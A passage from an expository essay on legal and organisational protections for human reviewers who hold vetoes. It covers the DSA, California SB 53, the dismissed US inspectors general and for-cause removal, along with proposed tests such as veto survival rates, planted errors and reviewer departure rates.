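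The GDPR also protects officers who work under a service contract rather than as employees. Lawmakers could give similar protection to content moderators and other reviewers who work for contractors. However, both judgments concerned employees, and neither decided whether a company may let a service contract expire because it disliked the officer's advice.

### Heads of compliance at large platforms

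The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have a compliance department that is independent of their operations. According to the text of Article 41 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body. Nobody may remove her without that body's prior approval. The company must also give her name to the European Commission and a national regulator, so both would learn if she were replaced.

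This protects the head of compliance from a product manager whose plans she has criticised. It does little to protect her from the people at the top of the company, because the article does not require them to have a reason for removing her. The article also gives her no veto, since she may "raise concerns and warn" the management body, but it can still go ahead.

The rule against removal protects only the head of the department, not other compliance officers or the moderators who decide on individual posts. A platform could therefore keep a respected head of compliance for years while replacing the people who supply her with evidence.

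### Whistleblowers at AI developers

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against employees who report dangers, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation). They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

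The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who expects a model to injure 40 people would not meet the second condition, though other California laws might protect her if she reported illegal conduct.

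SB 53 protects disclosing information, not refusing to approve a release. But an engineer who refuses and writes to her manager explaining the danger has also disclosed information to a superior. If the danger is serious enough, the law may protect her from punishment for that message. The company would then find it hard to show that it punished her only for the refusal, though it could still go ahead with the release.

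The law also makes it harder for an employer to defend a dismissal by citing another reason. Suppose a company fires the engineer a month after her warning and blames missed deadlines. She has to show that the warning was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. Amber Lynch's account of her dismissal by naviHealth also describes more than one cause. Under a similar standard, much of the uncertainty would count against the employer once she had shown that her objections played a part.

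A court can order temporary relief while the case continues if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. It must consider the chilling effect on other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Without such relief, colleagues may spend years watching the engineer fight for her job, which is one way a dismissal weakens a whole team. Under the order, the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

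Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly, except any director or officer accused in them. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual summary of the employee reports that the office has reviewed. A low number of reports could mean that companies are safe, or that employees do not trust the process.

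### The dismissed inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate fraud, waste and misconduct in US government agencies. They cannot block an agency's decisions, but they depend for their jobs on the president, who controls the departments they report on. During his first term, President Trump dismissed some of them, giving no reason beyond a "loss of confidence", according to Law & Crime. The law already required a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. In 2022 Congress responded to the dismissals by also requiring detailed, case-specific reasons.

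On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. *Storch v. Hegseth*, Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed, reports that the inspectors general learned of their dismissal from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. The leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for the notice and reasons that the law required, but had received no reply by late September, according to CBS News.

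Eight of the inspectors general sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She reasoned that losing 30 days in the job was not an irreparable injury, and that the president could lawfully remove them again after giving proper notice. The president had already nominated successors at four of the eight agencies. The case continues, and in July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial. The plaintiffs might still receive back pay.

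A notice rule is weak protection if the owner can dismiss the reviewer for any stated reason once the notice period ends. At a hypothetical salary of $200,000, 30 days' pay is about $16,400, which would hardly deter a government. The rule deters mainly through public embarrassment, but the press would have reported the dismissal of 17 inspectors general even without the rule.

The judge considered the injury to the dismissed inspectors general. SB 53 also requires courts to consider the effect on colleagues. That effect would have been a stronger argument for the inspectors general, because their successors now know how easily a president can remove them.

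### Officials whom a president can remove only for cause

Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook had stronger protection because federal law allows a president to remove a governor only for cause. Cook denied the allegations against her and argued that she had not been given the notice and chance to respond required by law. A district court blocked her removal, and an appeals court refused to suspend that order, according to DLA Piper (2026). She could therefore stay in her job while the case continued. This protected her more than reinstatement would have protected an inspector general, because the president could not just wait 30 days and remove her.

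On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the protection against removal without cause for Federal Reserve governors but struck it down for members of the Federal Trade Commission (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The court held, by six votes to three, that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president and be removable at will. It made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". The Federal Trade Commission enforces the agreement behind Meta's privacy reviews, and a president can now dismiss its members for being too strict or too lenient with a company.

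The ruling probably removes protection from officials at many similar agencies. It leaves open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials and ordinary civil servants. It does not prevent legislators from protecting reviewers at private companies, because the court based its decision on the president's constitutional powers.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead change what an agency needs in order to act, by requiring a minimum number of members to be present or a supermajority of votes. Suppose a five-seat commission needs four votes to act, and the president's party holds three seats. At least one member from the other party has to agree. If the president dismisses the other two members, the remaining three still cannot act until successors arrive.

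This works only if the rule requires four votes regardless of vacancies. If it requires four fifths of the members in office, the president can dismiss both dissenters and win by three votes to none. An AI company could use a similar rule for releases, with a fixed number of signatures and an outside body to fill vacancies. This would slow releases, and a dispute over appointments could block the release of even a safe model.

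### The cost of a protected reviewer

A veto is worth protecting only if it leads to better decisions than would be made without it. Most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm did worse than the algorithm. Stronger job security might have made them less afraid of public anger, but it would also have made them harder to replace without giving them better information.

A protected reviewer can also become slow, because the employer has little leverage if she lets cases pile up. Or she may be captured and start to serve the people she is supposed to check. A manager who cannot threaten her can still offer her interesting work, a promotion or friendship. Her job security then protects her from the people who want her to be stricter.

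If a reviewer wrongly blocks ten sound projects a year, each worth $20,000 to the owner, the owner loses $200,000 a year. If nobody can remove her during a six-year term, the total loss could reach $1.2 million, compared with $400,000 for a two-year term. A short term limits the damage but gives a reviewer less time to learn the job. If the term is renewable, she will also spend much of it close to a renewal decision.

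Employers may respond to strong protection against dismissal by choosing more compliant people. A minority of German legal scholars believe that the national rules at issue in the Leistritz case create economic pressure to keep an officer for a long time. An employer under that pressure has good reason to appoint someone who seems unlikely to object. Limits on dismissal therefore work better if the employer does not choose the reviewer alone.

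### Dismissal for poor work

American civil-service law is meant to protect officials without making them impossible to dismiss. Furman (2026) explains in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that agencies may remove most protected employees "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and only after giving them notice and a chance to respond. The case concerned Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor for almost ten years who had consistently received high praise. The Justice Department dismissed her by email in July 2025, citing the president's constitutional powers. She alleged that it fired her because of her father, the former FBI director James Comey, or because of her perceived politics.

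Judge Jesse Furman ruled that Maurene Comey's dismissal was unlawful (CBS News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*). In December, another court allowed a dismissed immigration judge to challenge the removal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). Immigration judges are a closer parallel to AI reviewers than prosecutors are, because they can refuse to order a deportation that the government wants.

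Under a standard based on efficiency, an employer could call a reviewer inefficient for blocking 30% of cases when colleagues block only 10%. The rules should therefore prohibit dismissing reviewers for a particular rejection or for how many cases they reject. The employer could still act on evidence of mistakes, lateness or dishonesty.

Independent assessors could gather that evidence fairly by examining a random sample of the reviewer's decisions, including approvals, without knowing which ones angered a manager. If she is wrong in 35% of them and her colleagues are wrong in 12% of similar cases, the employer has a good reason to retrain or dismiss her. If she is wrong in 13%, she is about as accurate as her colleagues, so her strictness is not the problem. The manager whose project she blocked should have no say in the outcome.

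The organisation also needs to ensure that removing the reviewer doesn't unblock the project. In the earlier example, the owner could gain $100,000 from a blocked launch by spending $70,000 to replace the reviewer with an automated check. Suppose the launch instead stays blocked until an independent panel considers it, even if the reviewer is replaced. If the panel has a 20% chance of approving the launch either way, replacing her costs $70,000 and doesn't make approval more likely. The owner might still replace her to avoid future vetoes, so the organisation still needs limits on dismissal.

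An appeal to a panel differs from reviewer shopping because the team gets only one more hearing, and the panel knows about the rejection and must give reasons. The panel can correct a bad veto without anyone having to dismiss the person who made it.

### Tests of a reviewer's power

An organisation can have all these rules and still have reviewers who achieve little. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "fictional human oversight" to describe reviewers who appear to be in control but cannot exercise independent judgment. They propose "explicit tests of reviewing power" to check whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need. Colorado's list of evidence for independent review does not include organisational protection.

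They suggest measuring how long reviews take, how often reviewers catch planted errors, and how often they override or escalate important recommendations. They also suggest that organisations check afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. The paper does not report a trial of these proposals.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who oversees each part of a system, who can halt it, and when to pass a problem to somebody else. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They acknowledge that compliance with oversight rules remains difficult to test because legal criteria are hard to turn into measurements. A completed template can show that an overseer lacks the power to halt a system, but not what happens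 to overseers who use that power.

### Vetoes that survive

The most direct way to test a veto is to track what finally happens to each rejected case. Suppose an organisation reviews 10,000 cases in a year and its reviewers block 300. Staff later get 240 of those through by another route, without fixing what was wrong.

| What happened to the blocked cases | Number |
|---|---|
| A manager reversed the rejection | 90 |
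| Another reviewer approved the case | 80 |
| Staff resubmitted it under a different category | 50 |
| An automated check approved it after a rule change | 20 |
| The case stayed blocked | 60 |
| Total | 300 |

Only 60 vetoes survived, which is 20% of the blocks and 0.6% of all cases, yet the organisation could report that its reviewers block 3% of cases. The breakdown also shows where to look for the cause. A company where managers reverse many vetoes needs a different remedy from one where staff look for a reviewer who will approve.

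Whoever counts must separate these cases from ones that passed because the team fixed the problem. A reviewer who rejects a dangerous design and later approves a safe one has used her veto successfully. The result also depends on how long the count runs. If 60 of the 240 cases took more than three months to get through, stopping the count at three months would give 120 surviving vetoes, or 40% of the blocks.

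A survival rate, the share of rejections that stand, does not show whether the rejections were correct. If 60 of 300 rejections stood, the 20% survival rate is ideal if those 60 were the only correct ones, but if all 300 were correct, 240 were wrongly overturned. An independent panel could judge a random sample of the rejected cases, and the organisation could then calculate separate survival rates for correct and mistaken rejections.

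Managers can raise the survival rate of vetoes without giving anyone more power. They can give a resubmitted project a new case number so that nobody connects it with the old rejection, and they can discourage reviewers from blocking anything controversial. If reviewers then block only 50 cases and 45 stay blocked, the survival rate rises from 20% to 90%, but the number of surviving vetoes falls from 60 to 45. An organisation should therefore publish surviving vetoes both as a share of all vetoes and as a share of all cases.

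### Planted errors

Testers can add cases with known faults to a reviewer's queue, as airport screening software does with fictional threats and Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Those tests measure whether people notice and reject a problem. To test the veto, testers also have to check whether a manager or colleague undoes the rejection. Somebody outside the chain of command must be ready to stop each planted case before it affects a real person.

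To estimate how many errors reviewers notice but let through, testers could also show them a similar set of faulty cases in an anonymous session where their answers have no consequences.

| Stage | Errors |
|---|---|
| Reviewers identify the error in the anonymous session | 80 of 100 |
| Reviewers block the case in their normal work | 50 of 100 |
| The case is still blocked at the end of the process | 20 of 100 |

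Better training might help with the 20 errors that reviewers missed even in the anonymous session. The drop from 80 to 50 may come from fear, but reviewers may also have had less time in their normal work, or paid closer attention in the anonymous session because they knew it was a test. Testers could reduce this doubt by allowing the same time per case in both settings. Neither training nor extra time would help with the 30 cases that reviewers blocked and somebody else later let through.

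Small tests give imprecise estimates of how often reviewers block errors. If reviewers block 50 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly lie between 40% and 60%, but if they block 10 of 20, it could lie anywhere from 27% to 73%. Testers also have to record how many sound cases reviewers block, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Testers usually plant kinds of errors they already know about, so a good result is little evidence of how reviewers would handle unfamiliar failures. Planted errors may also fail to reproduce the pressure on reviewers, because nobody loses a bonus when a fictional case is blocked, and a manager who knows the case is fictional has no reason to object. The test must therefore be hidden from at least some managers as well as from the reviewers. An employer could cheat by choosing obvious errors, warning staff when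 a test is due, or telling reviewers how to recognise a planted case.

### Who leaves

Comparing departure rates can show whether reviewers are penalized for objecting often. Suppose a company has 160 reviewers with similar work. Over a year, 12 of the 40 who block the most cases leave (30%), compared with 12 of the other 120 (10%). If objecting made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In a company a quarter of the size, with 3 of 10 leaving compared with 3 of 30, it would arise about 15% of the time.

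Even if frequent objectors clearly leave more often than other reviewers, there are several possible explanations. They may have been less accurate, or they may have resigned because they found the work distressing. Investigators could compare reviewers who performed equally well on planted errors and were assigned cases at random. If frequent objectors still leave three times as often, poor work is an unlikely explanation.

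Investigators should track other penalties as well as dismissals. The audit partners who issued adverse opinions mostly kept their jobs but lost clients, fees and prestige. An employer can likewise move a strict reviewer to easy cases, cut her hours, or let her contract expire. If investigators count only dismissals, the employer can make its record look better by using these penalties instead of firing reviewers.

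The measure fails if all reviewers are already afraid to object. They will all have low blocking rates, and those who block slightly more than others may leave no more often. Investigators can look for this fear by comparing the same reviewers' decisions before and after a well-known objector leaves. If blocking rates in similar cases fall across the team, the remaining reviewers probably learned from the departure not to object, even if the employer did not intend it.

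To keep employers from using the records behind these tests against strict reviewers, an outside auditor or regulator could hold the names and give the employer only the totals. In a team of five, even the totals might reveal who objected, so the auditor might have to combine results from several teams or years before reporting them.
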